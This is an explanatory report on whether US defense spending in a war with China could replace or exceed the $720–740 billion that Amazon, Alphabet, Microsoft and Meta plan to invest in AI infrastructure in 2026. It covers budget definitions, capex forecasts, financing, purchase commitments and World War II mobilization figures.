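# Wartime US defense budgets compared with private AI capital spending

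## What is being compared, and how to compare it fairly

The combined spending of a few American technology companies on infrastructure for artificial intelligence (AI) now approaches the cost of the US military. Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of the money goes into data centers and the chips that fill them. The US defense budget for fiscal 2026 was about $1 trillion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) compares that budget with a larger private figure, $828 billion, which also includes the rocket and AI company SpaceX.

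The comparison matters most if the United States and China go to war. A war could cut AI companies off from the chips and financing they depend on, but it could also raise the defense budget steeply, as some earlier wars did. The comparison helps in judging whether the extra government money could replace the lost private investment, or even raise AI spending above what it would have been in peacetime.

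### Why AI forecasters ask

The question comes from attempts to predict AI progress, which depends heavily on how much computing power developers can buy. In *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Sosis writes that most such forecasts assume any war over Taiwan will be largely about AI. Sosis thinks a war might well start for other reasons, before either government pays much attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. When the post appeared, the prediction market Manifold put the chance of an invasion at around 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. Sosis, who disclaims any expertise on China, thought the 2027 figure was a bit high and had bet against it, but thought these markets leave out blockades.

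Forecasters mostly leave out the possibility of war. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. These are supposed to take everything into account, but according to Sosis they do not mention a conflict. In another scenario Sosis cites, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and does so in response to American cyberattacks on Chinese AI work. Sosis asks forecasters to state that they have left out war, and asks people with more knowledge to model how a war would affect AI.

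Sosis speculates mostly about chips. One estimate cited in the post is that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, the Taiwanese company on which American AI firms rely. Another is that world output of microprocessors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. (A commenter objected that the gloomier estimate dates from 2022, and that TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona.) Sosis also considers that war could speed up AI development, since leaders who recognize the importance of AGI during a war might launch secret projects modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Sosis doesn't estimate either effect in dollars. Anyone who wants to include a war in a forecast needs such an estimate, and so has to decide what to count on each side of the comparison.

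### What each figure counts

Capital expenditure, or capex, is the money a company spends on long-lived assets. For hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data-center fleets, these are mainly servers, chips and buildings. Alphabet put about 65 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter of 2026 into servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest went into data centers with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Wages and electricity for running the finished centers are operating costs.

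The midpoint of the four companies' forecasts, $730 billion, is a little rough as a measure of AI investment. Amazon's part covers cash spending, whereas Fitzgerald's tally of what Amazon has already spent also includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Most of Amazon's capex goes to its cloud division, but some goes elsewhere. On the other hand, capex leaves out much of what other firms build for the hyperscalers to rent. Meta, for example, owns only a fifth of a group of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings. Capex also leaves out commitments to future purchases. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of these at the end of the third quarter, more than all four companies' capex for the year, though part of that will go to energy and inventory.

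The defense budget is harder to define. The broadest of the usual official measures is the national defense budget, known in federal accounts as function 050. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2017) explains that this measure groups spending by purpose, not by agency, so it adds nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy and some smaller items to the Department of Defense budget. The Department of Defense accounts for roughly 96 percent of the total. The measure excludes veterans' benefits and homeland security. The Heritage Foundation calculates that the fiscal 2024 defense budget could be $842 billion or $1.2 trillion, depending on what is counted. The higher figure includes veterans' programs.

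Defense spending is also divided into discretionary money, which Congress provides through appropriations acts, and mandatory money, which other laws provide. In 2017, mandatory money made up about 2 percent of defense spending and mostly paid for retirement benefits. For fiscal 2027 (October 2026 through September 2027), the administration wants $350 billion in mandatory money, nearly a quarter of its whole defense request. It hopes to get it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by simple majority.

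Headlines about "the defense bill" usually refer to something narrower still, the House defense appropriations bill. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act* puts that bill at $1.072 trillion. It contains no mandatory funding and no military construction, which Congress funds in a separate bill. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives the department's full request, and the White House (2026) gives the request for national defense as a whole.

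| Measure for fiscal 2027 | Billions of dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Defense appropriations bill, House committee version | 1,072 | House Appropriations Committee |
| Department of Defense request, discretionary only | 1,100 | Department of War |
| National defense request, discretionary only | 1,154 | White House |
| Department of Defense request, with mandatory money | 1,450 | Department of War |
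| National defense request, with mandatory money | 1,504 | White House |

The top and bottom rows differ by $432 billion, more than half of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. Even official figures are easy to confuse. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) gives the requested increase as $445 billion, or 42 percent, while its *Department of War*, a chapter of the same budget, gives $441 billion, or 44 percent. Both describe the total as $1.5 trillion, but the $445 billion increase is for the national defense budget and the $441 billion increase is for the department alone. For comparisons across decades, the national defense budget with mandatory money is the safest choice because it does not change when Congress moves a program to another department or another kind of bill. On that measure, the fiscal 2026 budget is $1,058 billion.

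All the figures in the table are budget authority, which is permission to commit money. The department then signs contracts, a step that the Congressional Research Service's *A Defense Budget Primer* (1998) calls obligating the funds. The Treasury pays as the work gets done, often a year or more after the authority was granted. These payments are called outlays, and they can differ widely from budget authority in a single year. For fiscal 2027, a table published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) lists $1,697 billion of authority and $1,835 billion of outlays for one large block of federal spending that includes defense. Outlays are higher because bills from earlier years are still coming due.

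At the start of a war, authority instead rises faster than outlays, because Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation, which is money voted outside the annual budget, before the government can spend it. Mandatory funding ties the timing of outlays even less closely to authority. It gives the Pentagon "more flexibility on when we obligate those funds," according to its acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Capex is closer to outlays than to authority, and Alphabet's purchase commitments are more like obligations. A wartime budget of, say, $2 trillion in authority would therefore overstate what the government could spend on data centers in its first year.

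### Why the wartime increase is the better comparator

A capital budget pays for things that last for years, while much of a defense budget pays for people, fuel and upkeep. In fiscal 2026, according to the Department of War, military personnel cost $197 billion, and operation and maintenance, which covers training, repairs, health care and administration, cost $355 billion. Together they made up about 55 percent of the department's budget, compared with an average of 65 percent from 2001 to 2017. Procurement of weapons cost $219 billion, and research and development cost $209 billion. If those two accounts are the Pentagon's closest equivalent to a capital budget, the four companies already spend about 70 percent more. Even so, the two accounts overstate the Pentagon's capital spending, because procurement includes missiles and shells that the armed forces buy to use up.

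Another reason to set the existing budget aside is that the government already spends that money in peacetime. A war would not free it up, because soldiers would still need pay and ships would still need crews. A war would increase public spending and reduce private investment, so the fair comparison is between that increase and that reduction.

An increase can also be divided quite differently from the budget it adds to. Of the $441 billion that the Pentagon wants to add in fiscal 2027, almost three-quarters would go to procurement ($194 billion) and research and development ($134 billion), and only $8 billion to personnel. But that is a peacetime buildup. In a shooting war, the money would go first to new recruits, far more fuel and replacements for lost ships and aircraft, and only then to AI. The wartime increase is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what the government could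 move into AI infrastructure without cutting something else.

### Carrying an old war's spending to the present

Nobody knows what a war with China would cost, so estimates start from past wars. There are three common ways to update the old figures, and a hypothetical example shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

Suppose a country with a $100 billion economy went to war long ago. Its defense budget rose from $2 billion to $12 billion, and its economy stayed the same size during the war. Prices have since risen twentyfold. Today the country's economy produces $30 trillion a year and its defense budget is $1 trillion.

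Adjusting for inflation turns the old $10 billion increase into $200 billion. This is the right way to measure how much the old war effort bought, but it is a poor guide to what a country could do now because it ignores real economic growth. In the example, the entire $12 billion wartime budget becomes $240 billion, less than a quarter of the country's current peacetime budget.

Using the multiple of the prewar budget gives a very different result. The old budget grew sixfold, and six times $1 trillion is $6 trillion, an increase of $5 trillion. The weakness of this method is that it depends heavily on the size of the prewar budget. A country that kept a tiny army before the war will show a large multiple, and applying it to a large modern budget assumes that the modern country is just as unprepared. If the prewar budget had been $4 billion, with the same peak, the multiple would fall from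 six to three and today's increase from $5 trillion to $2 trillion.

The remaining method measures the increase in percentage points of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Defense rose from 2 percent of GDP to 12 percent, and those 10 points equal $3 trillion in a $30 trillion economy. With the higher prewar budget of $4 billion, the rise would be 8 points, or $2.4 trillion, so the result depends much less on the starting point.

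Depending on the method of comparison, the defense budget increase from the same imaginary war is about a quarter, nearly seven times, or about four times the $730 billion in private AI investment. The choice of method can therefore largely determine the conclusion.

Points of GDP suit this question best. They measure how much of its output a society devoted to war, and private AI investment can be measured against output in the same way. The White House projects GDP of $32.5 trillion for 2026, so one point is worth about $325 billion. The four companies' capex then equals about 2.2 points, and the national defense budget about 3.3. This method assumes that people today would accept the same sacrifice as their grandparents, and that the economy would stay the same size in a war that might wreck its trade with Asia. Inflation-adjusted dollars remain useful as a low estimate, while the multiple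 by which wartime budgets exceeded peacetime ones mostly reflects how small the peacetime army was.

### Replacing and exceeding

Government money *replaces* private investment if it makes up for what the war removed, and *exceeds* it if total AI investment ends up higher than it would have been in peacetime. For example, if companies would have invested $100 billion in a peaceful year and war cuts this to $40 billion, public spending of $60 billion on AI infrastructure replaces the loss. Public spending of $90 billion brings the total to $130 billion, which exceeds the peacetime level. If the government spends $50 billion, it outspends the companies, but the country still has $10 billion less AI investment than it would have without the war.

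The peacetime level changes from year to year. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, so spending during a war that year would have to be compared with $1 trillion, not with the $730 billion of 2026. Public money can also displace some of the private money that survives. If the government uses its $60 billion to buy chips that the companies would have bought with their remaining $40 billion, and they cut their spending to $25 billion as a result, the total is $85 billion and only part of the loss is replaced.

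Dollars are an imperfect unit for this comparison. If Taiwan's chip plants stopped working, buyers would bid up the price of chips from the remaining plants, and $60 billion of public money would buy fewer chips than the $60 billion of private money it replaced.

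## Private AI capital spending in 2026 and 2027

How much a war would reduce capital spending depends on how much the companies would otherwise have spent. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta kept raising their combined plans for 2026, from a little over $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by late October. The United States was at war with Iran that year.

Company executives provide these forecasts, known as guidance, and update them with each quarter's results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on October 29 that he still expected to spend $220 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, forecast about $170 billion for the calendar year (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Meta's range is $135–145 billion (杨, 2026,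 *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*). Alphabet left its range at $195–205 billion. It had raised that range in July from $180–190 billion, when analysts expected $187.8 billion (S&P Global, 2026). The table follows Fitzgerald's tally, with Microsoft's latest quarter from Chittum.

| Company | Plan for 2026 in January ($ billions) | Plan for 2026 in October | Spent in July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
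| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 | 210.2 |

In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the four companies spent 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. Vanguard, the asset manager, reports that a group of hyperscalers it does not name spent $97 billion in 2020, $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Alphabet's spending rose each quarter from $24.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $27.9 billion, $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and then $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

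By the end of September the four had spent more than $515 billion, so their plans leave roughly $205–225 billion for the last quarter. They could miss that target, because Alphabet would have to raise its quarterly spending from $51 billion to at least $63 billion, and Meta from $35 billion to at least $49 billion. Microsoft has already cut its plan by $5 billion because other firms delivered data-center capacity late, though Hood said, "We still have demand that exceeds supply." The supply of finished capacity therefore limits spending even in peacetime.

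Planned spending for the whole year equals about 2.2 percent of GDP, but a full year at the third-quarter pace would total about $840 billion, or 2.6 percent.

### What the total covers

Including finance leases makes little difference to total spending. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reports that Amazon's spending in the third quarter was $75.9 billion by the company's own count. Fitzgerald's tally, which includes finance leases, is $78.7 billion.

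Amazon's other businesses matter more. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion, or 65 percent. The growth rates Fitzgerald gives imply a share nearer 79 percent in the second quarter. The rest pays for things like warehouses and delivery, and D'Innocenzio notes that the $220 billion also covers robots and satellites. If about 30 percent of the year's budget is spent outside AWS, that is about $65 billion, though a little of it may also go to AI.

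The total also excludes AI investment by other companies, including Oracle, which runs a large cloud business, and SpaceX, which now owns some of the world's biggest AI data centers. Smaller data-center firms also build capacity and rent it to the giants. Alphabet warned in July that renting cloud capacity, which costs more than using its own, would put some pressure on its profit margins. Alphabet records this rent as an operating cost, and the capital spending appears in the data-center owner's accounts. Alphabet also now sells complete systems built around its TPU AI chips, and it attributed part of its cash shortfall to stock for those sales. Its inventory, which doesn't count as capex, rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September.

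It is harder to tell how much of this spending is in the United States, since the companies report capital spending for the whole world. An indirect check is to compare it with total US investment in AI. *AI data centers*, a collection of research by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. In that quarter the four companies spent about $130 billion worldwide, an annual rate of roughly 1.6 percent of GDP. Excluding Amazon's warehouses narrows the difference. But the US total also includes other companies' investment, so the four companies' US spending should be well below it. Their worldwide spending is not, which suggests that a sizable part of it goes abroad, though differences in timing and definition could account for some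 of the gap.

Data centers in Europe or the Gulf would probably contribute little to an American mobilization, and a government program to replace lost investment would build mainly in the United States. Using the worldwide total for private spending therefore somewhat overstates how much public money such a program would need.

### How much of it is AI

No company publishes a separate figure for AI capital spending. Alphabet attributes "the vast majority" of its third-quarter spending to technical infrastructure that supports its AI investments. Amazon attributes the growth in its purchases primarily to AI. Neither statement includes a percentage, so the amount spent on AI has to be estimated.

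One way to estimate AI's share is to treat spending before the boom as the ordinary level and count everything above it as AI. Vanguard's group spent $159 billion in 2022 and $154 billion in 2023. Subtracting about $150 billion from the four companies' $730 billion leaves $580 billion for AI, or roughly four-fifths of the total. Some of the 2023 spending was already for AI, which makes this estimate too low, but ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's retail network have both grown since, which makes it too high.

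Another way to estimate AI spending is to subtract other spending from the total. Removing the $65 billion that Amazon spends outside AWS leaves $665 billion. If a fifth of that is for customers' storage, databases and websites, the AI part is about $530 billion. If almost none of it is, the AI part is close to $665 billion.

So $580 billion, or about 1.8 percent of GDP, is a reasonable central estimate for 2026, with a range of perhaps $530 billion to $665 billion. AI spending is hard to separate from conventional spending. Jassy says that customers who invest in AI also buy more of AWS's ordinary services, so some of the conventional servers exist because of AI. A government at war could also use conventional servers.

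### Servers wear out sooner than buildings

Alphabet gives the most detail about what its capital spending buys. Its third-quarter spending was split about 65 to 35 between equipment and buildings. In July it had planned a 60 to 40 split, according to S&P Global, but that plan grouped networking with buildings, so the difference does not show a shift toward servers. Microsoft's split is similar or slightly more weighted toward equipment. About three-quarters of its $45.2 billion in capital spending went into short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to 陆 (2026) in *微软最新财报出炉*, and higher memory and storage prices raised spending on those assets.

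Servers last six years, so they need replacing long before most buildings do. If the 65 percent share holds for the $580 billion of AI spending, about $377 billion of it is equipment. Replacing that equipment evenly over six years would cost $63 billion a year, without adding any capacity. If the companies bought $377 billion of equipment every year for six years, they would then have to spend that much annually to keep the fleet from shrinking.

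They are still far from that point. Alphabet's depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its life, was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on new assets. Most of today's spending is therefore expansion. But depreciation rose 49 percent in a year, and it does not yet cover equipment still being built or assembled. At the end of September, Alphabet had $145.3 billion of these unfinished assets (Sean, 2026, *Purchase Commitments, Explained*), more than its capital spending in the first nine months of the year.

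If a war stopped deliveries for two years, existing servers would keep running but would use up a third of the six-year life that accountants estimate. Owners who could not get new chips would almost certainly run old ones for longer, at some cost in electricity and repairs. The buildings would hold their value much longer than the servers. A government that wanted to replace private investment would have to keep buying chips, because the advantage from a single large appropriation would fade within a few years.

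### Forecasts for 2027

The companies have not given spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" that year and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Outside forecasts range from $1 trillion to more than $1.5 trillion.

Fitzgerald's $1 trillion is the lowest figure and covers only the four companies. Vanguard shows an analyst consensus of about $1.1 trillion. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) describes research on six companies by the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings. The $1.3 trillion must be for a single year, since the four largest companies alone would spend more than that over 2026 and 2027 combined. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports the highest figure, more than $1.5 trillion, from the research firm TrendForce. Yicai, the Chinese business outlet that published 陆's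 article, reported in September that Morgan Stanley expected worldwide cloud capital spending of $1.2 trillion.

| Forecaster | Companies counted | 2026 ($ billions) | 2027 ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | 720–740 | about 1,000 |
| Analyst consensus, from Vanguard | Hyperscalers, unnamed | 777 | about 1,100 |
| Morgan Stanley | Cloud companies worldwide | – | 1,200 |
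| S&P Global Ratings | The four, Oracle and SpaceX | – | over 1,300 |
| TrendForce | The four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | 957 | over 1,500 |

Much of the disagreement among the forecasts comes from which companies they count. TrendForce's nine companies spend $957 billion in 2026, about $227 billion more than the four. If the nine increased their spending by about 37 percent, as Fitzgerald expects the four to do, they would spend $1.31 trillion in 2027. The difference in companies counted therefore accounts for around three-fifths of the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts. The rest comes from different growth forecasts. TrendForce expects 60 percent, recently raised from 50, while the consensus in Vanguard's chart implies about 42.

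A baseline for a war between the United States and China should exclude Chinese companies, which are four of the nine in TrendForce's total. Based on the American figures, peacetime capital spending in 2027 would be $1 trillion for the four largest US companies, or 3.1 percent of 2026 US GDP, and $1.3 trillion with Oracle and SpaceX included, or 4.0 percent. If the four companies' non-AI spending stayed near $150 billion, they would spend about $850 billion on AI.

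After that, the consensus forecast in Vanguard's chart stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Forecasts that far ahead deserve little weight, since guidance for 2026 moved by about $90 billion within the year. They do suggest that analysts don't expect the growth of the past two years to continue indefinitely. If they are right, a war that began in 2029 would interrupt roughly as much investment as one that began in 2027.

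### Who pays

Until recently the four companies paid for almost everything out of the cash their businesses produced, but in the latest quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than they took in. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was $62.4 billion over the 12 months to September, down 70 percent from $209.1 billion a year earlier. More than half of that decline came in the latest quarter.

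Amazon has gone furthest in spending more cash than its operations bring in. Its free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025, according to its results for that year. For the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion. Its operations brought in $168.3 billion, 29 percent more than a year before, but purchases of property and equipment grew by $94.8 billion.

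Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter was minus $9.1 billion. The company covered the shortfall by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock. Part of the shortfall will not recur, because it came from a $5.2 billion European fine and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been only slightly negative. Meta's free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion. Microsoft remains the exception, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) describes a widening divide between it and rivals that rely more on capital markets.

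S&P Global Ratings expects negative free operating cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 at all six companies it follows, including Microsoft, whose latest results suggest a better outlook. It expects no recovery before 2029, and assumes that AI revenue will pick up in 2028 while capital spending slows. Epoch is more optimistic, concluding in a case study of the AI developer Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing power at the leading labs.

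Outside partners finance a growing share of the spending. Gibson describes joint ventures and special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to own a single project and borrow against it. Some deals include residual value guarantees, in which the technology company promises to make up the difference if a building is worth less than planned. Alphabet also guarantees other firms' data-center leases. Lenders will finance a little-known developer if Alphabet will pay the rent when the tenant can't. Alphabet had signed guarantees on $48.0 billion of these leases by September, up from $16.9 billion in December, and had promised another $27.7 billion, according to Sean (2026), in *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*. With guarantees for power equipment and other items, the total is $98.5 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

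### What could stop, and what is under contract

Funding from investors can stop faster than other funding. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after it reported results in October, erasing $500 billion of market value, over concerns about heavy spending and slow growth in search advertising. A war in the Pacific would frighten investors far more. A company that had planned to sell shares or bonds the month war began might find no buyers at an acceptable price.

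The companies could fund most of their capital spending without investors. Operating cash covered 82 percent of Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter and 94 percent of Meta's. Over the past year it covered about 80 percent of Amazon's net purchases. Microsoft needed no outside money. If capital markets closed and the companies' sales held up, spending at the 2026 pace would have to fall by a fifth at most. The companies would need investors more if capital spending kept growing faster than operating cash. If Alphabet's spending rose 37 percent in 2027 and its operating cash grew 13 percent, the rate of the first nine months of 2026, cash would cover only about 68 percent of its spending. Both estimates assume steady sales, but a war would hurt advertising and retail, which produce much of the cash at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon.

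Contracts, however, oblige companies to keep paying. Alphabet's purchase commitments stood at $811 billion at the end of June, according to Chang's *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (2026). They had risen by nearly $500 billion in a single quarter, according to 金融界's *Alphabet(GOOGL.US)AI军备竞赛“押注”加速* (2026). By the end of September they had reached $924 billion. Sean compares Alphabet's commitments with those of Amazon and Meta. Microsoft publishes no total.

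| Company | Purchase commitments, September 2026 ($ billions) | Due soonest | Leases not yet begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924.4, at maximum contract values and with open orders | 213.4 within 12 months | 130.5 |
| Meta | 454.5, non-cancelable only | 45.9 in late 2026, 121.4 in 2027 | 355.7 |
| Amazon | 159.6, property and equipment only | 14.0 in late 2026, 63.9 in 2027 | 164.9 |

Sean warns against adding up the first column because each company counts differently. Where prices or volumes can vary, Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay, while Amazon counts the least. About $122 billion of Alphabet's total consists mainly of open purchase orders. Those may be the easiest part to cancel, since Amazon can generally cancel its own routine orders and leaves them out of its figure for that reason. Amazon also lists $94.8 billion of energy, content and software contracts separately.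 Much of Meta's total is rent for other companies' cloud capacity, which will never appear in Meta's capital spending.

Amazon's figure is the best guide to how much capital spending is committed, because it covers only property and equipment that the company has agreed to acquire. The $63.9 billion due in 2027 equals 29 percent of its 2026 budget. Even if Amazon spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, more than two-thirds of its 2027 spending would not yet be under firm contract. Meta has less flexibility because its commitments for 2027, at $121.4 billion, are close to its whole capital budget for 2026, although the two figures cover different things.

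The firmest obligations are for electricity and buildings. Alphabet's energy agreements run for up to 26 years and generally have take-or-pay terms, which require it to pay for a minimum amount of power whether or not it uses it. Leases can be nearly as binding, and the three companies have signed about $650 billion of leases that have not yet begun, some for 30 years.

Alphabet's commitments depend on the other side performing, so a chip supplier whose factory has closed cannot collect for servers it never delivers. Long-term supply agreements would keep investment going after demand weakened in an ordinary slump, but they would do little to sustain it in a war over Taiwan, because the shortage would begin with the supplier. Alphabet would keep the cash it had set aside for chips but still owe for power and for buildings with too few servers in them. If the same shortage bankrupted some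 of the smaller firms whose leases it guarantees, Alphabet would also owe their rent.

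## World War II: the military budget and the factories the government paid for

World War II is the only time the US government took over most of the country's industrial investment. Between fiscal 1940 and fiscal 1944, defense spending rose from 1.7 percent of GDP to about 37 percent. Private investment fell by nearly two-thirds, and the government paid for about two-thirds of all new factories and industrial machinery.

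### How fast spending rose

Fiscal years then ran from July through June, so fiscal 1941 began just after the fall of France and fiscal 1942 began five months before Pearl Harbor. The table's dollar figures come from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. The shares of GDP come from *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, which draws on Treasury and White House budget office data.

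| Fiscal year | Defense outlays ($ billions) | Defense, % of GDP | Federal receipts, % of GDP | Deficit, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 1941 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 4.3 |
| 1942 | 25.7 | 17.8 | 10.1 | 14.2 |
| 1943 | 66.7 | 37.0 | 13.3 | 30.3 |
| 1944 | 79.1 | 37.8 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| 1945 | 83.0 | 37.5 | 20.4 | 21.5 |
| 1946 | 42.7 | 19.2 | 17.6 | 7.2 |

These shares use older estimates of GDP. The White House budget office's *Introduction to the Historical Tables*, from the fiscal 2025 budget, uses revised GDP and puts total federal outlays in 1944 at 42.7 percent of GDP instead of 43.6, which lowers defense to about 37.0 percent. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) gives a higher figure for defense, more than 40 percent in 1943 and 1944. That is consistent with the national accounts, which use calendar years and define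 defense spending differently. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* shows $97.3 billion for calendar 1944. The 37 percent figure is more comparable to today's national defense budget, and it makes the wartime increase about 35 percentage points of GDP.

At first the US was short of weapons factories, not money. The War Department alone received about $36 billion in funding between June 1940 and December 1941, when the US entered the war, according to FEE, a free-market foundation. Bureau of Economic Analysis data put all defense spending in calendar 1940 and 1941 at only $18.2 billion. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, said "the pinch came in getting money turned into weapons." Barely 5 percent of the real defense spending from 1940 to the end of the war had taken place by December 1941, according to *The economic consequences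 of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025). By then, manufacturers had finished only one in 12 of the aircraft they would eventually build.

### Where the workers, money and materials came from

The economy had a great deal of slack in 1940, when the official unemployment rate was 14.6 percent, or 9.5 percent if people in emergency government jobs count as employed. By 1944 the rate was 1.2 percent. Higgs (1992) argues in *Wartime Prosperity?* that the draft alone would have caused most of this drop. The armed forces grew by 10.9 million people over those four years, while unemployment fell by 7.5 million at most, so the war economy also needed people who had not been looking for work, including teenagers, women and retirees. The average workweek in manufacturing rose from 38.1 hours to 45.2. By fiscal 1944, 40 percent of the labor force was in the armed forces or worked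 for them or their suppliers, up from 2 percent in 1940.

Factories also had unused capacity. White (1949), in *Financing Industrial Expansion for War*, writes that the mobilization plans of the 1930s relied almost entirely on converting existing plants, probably because the Depression had left so many of them underused. Double and even triple shifts became much more common after Pearl Harbor. The War Production Board, the agency that ran industrial mobilization, estimated that working existing plants harder raised output nearly as much as building new ones did.

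Taxes paid for a growing part of the war. Federal receipts tripled as a share of GDP, and by 1944 personal and corporate income taxes supplied 79 percent of them. Receipts covered only 31 percent of federal spending in fiscal 1943 but nearly half in each of the next two years. The Treasury borrowed the rest, partly by selling war bonds to households with rising incomes and little to spend them on. The Federal Reserve kept this borrowing cheap by pegging the interest rate on government bonds barely above zero. A central bank holding such a peg has to buy whatever bonds private investors won't buy at that rate, and the money supply grew rapidly. Debt held by the public rose from 42 percent of GDP in 1941 to 106 percent in 1945.

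The government then used controls to direct materials and labor toward weapons. It stopped production of cars, civilian housing and most consumer durables, as VoxEU describes, and the military had first claim on materials for food and clothing. Consumers needed ration coupons for meat, gasoline, shoes, sugar, coffee and many other goods. Officials capped prices and allocated raw materials among factories. Without these measures, the extra public spending would have raised the price of steel and labor, and carmakers would have kept buying both.

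### Private investment and the argument over prosperity

Private fixed investment, which includes housing, dropped from $18.1 billion in 1941 to $10.4 billion in 1942 and $6.1 billion in 1943. Higgs calculates that, after inflation, gross private investment fell by 64 percent from 1941 to 1943 and never exceeded 55 percent of its 1941 level during the four war years. In 1943 and 1944 it did not cover the wear on existing buildings and machines. Private fixed investment recovered almost as soon as the controls ended, reaching $31.1 billion in 1946.

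The government caused much of this collapse by banning many of the things companies would have invested in and taking the materials needed for others. In a war over Taiwan, by contrast, private AI investment would fall whatever the US government decided.

Economists dispute whether the country as a whole prospered. On the usual measure, real output in 1944 was nearly double that of 1939, and textbooks credit the war with ending the Depression. Higgs objects that weapons are neither consumer goods nor equipment for making them later. Excluding military spending, output fell by 14 percent from 1941 to 1943 and then jumped by 27 percent in 1946. Higgs also distrusts the official price indexes, which missed black markets and declining quality. Adjusted with a price index by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz that allows for more wartime inflation, consumption per person fell by 6 percent from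 1941 to 1943. People also worked longer hours and in more dangerous jobs.

One objection is that the civilian population shrank by nearly five million between 1941 and 1944 as the armed forces grew, so civilians had more per head than these averages suggest. Another comes from Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income accounting, who argued that in a war for survival, victory is at least as important a goal as individual welfare, and so weapons belong in national output. Higgs's most extreme series therefore depends on a judgment about what output is for. Higgs also accepts that civilians were probably better off on average than in the 1930s. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion that consumption roughly stagnated or fell a little from its 1941 level. Neither side disputes that private investment fell.

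Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing, meaning output per combined unit of labor and capital, fell by 1.4 percent a year over that period. It had risen by about 3 percent a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. Field blames the sudden switch to unfamiliar products, along with shortages, hoarding and stoppages. His estimates conflict with the popular story that American factories learned to make weapons ever faster and kept the benefit afterward. Workers did get faster at making each weapon, but most of what they learned applied only to that product, and production of most of these weapons soon stopped.

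The wartime figures are uncertain because nobody knows how to value new weapons. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices did not rise, but if it was worth less, some of the extra cost was inflation and productivity was lower. Comparing 1941 with 1948 largely avoids this problem, since Field treats both as peacetime years. Rockoff's *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* calls Field's book "persuasively argued and provocative." The economist Robert J. Gordon, who has credited the war with lasting productivity gains, remains unconvinced. If Field is right, a crash program buys less per dollar than the same investment made at an ordinary pace.

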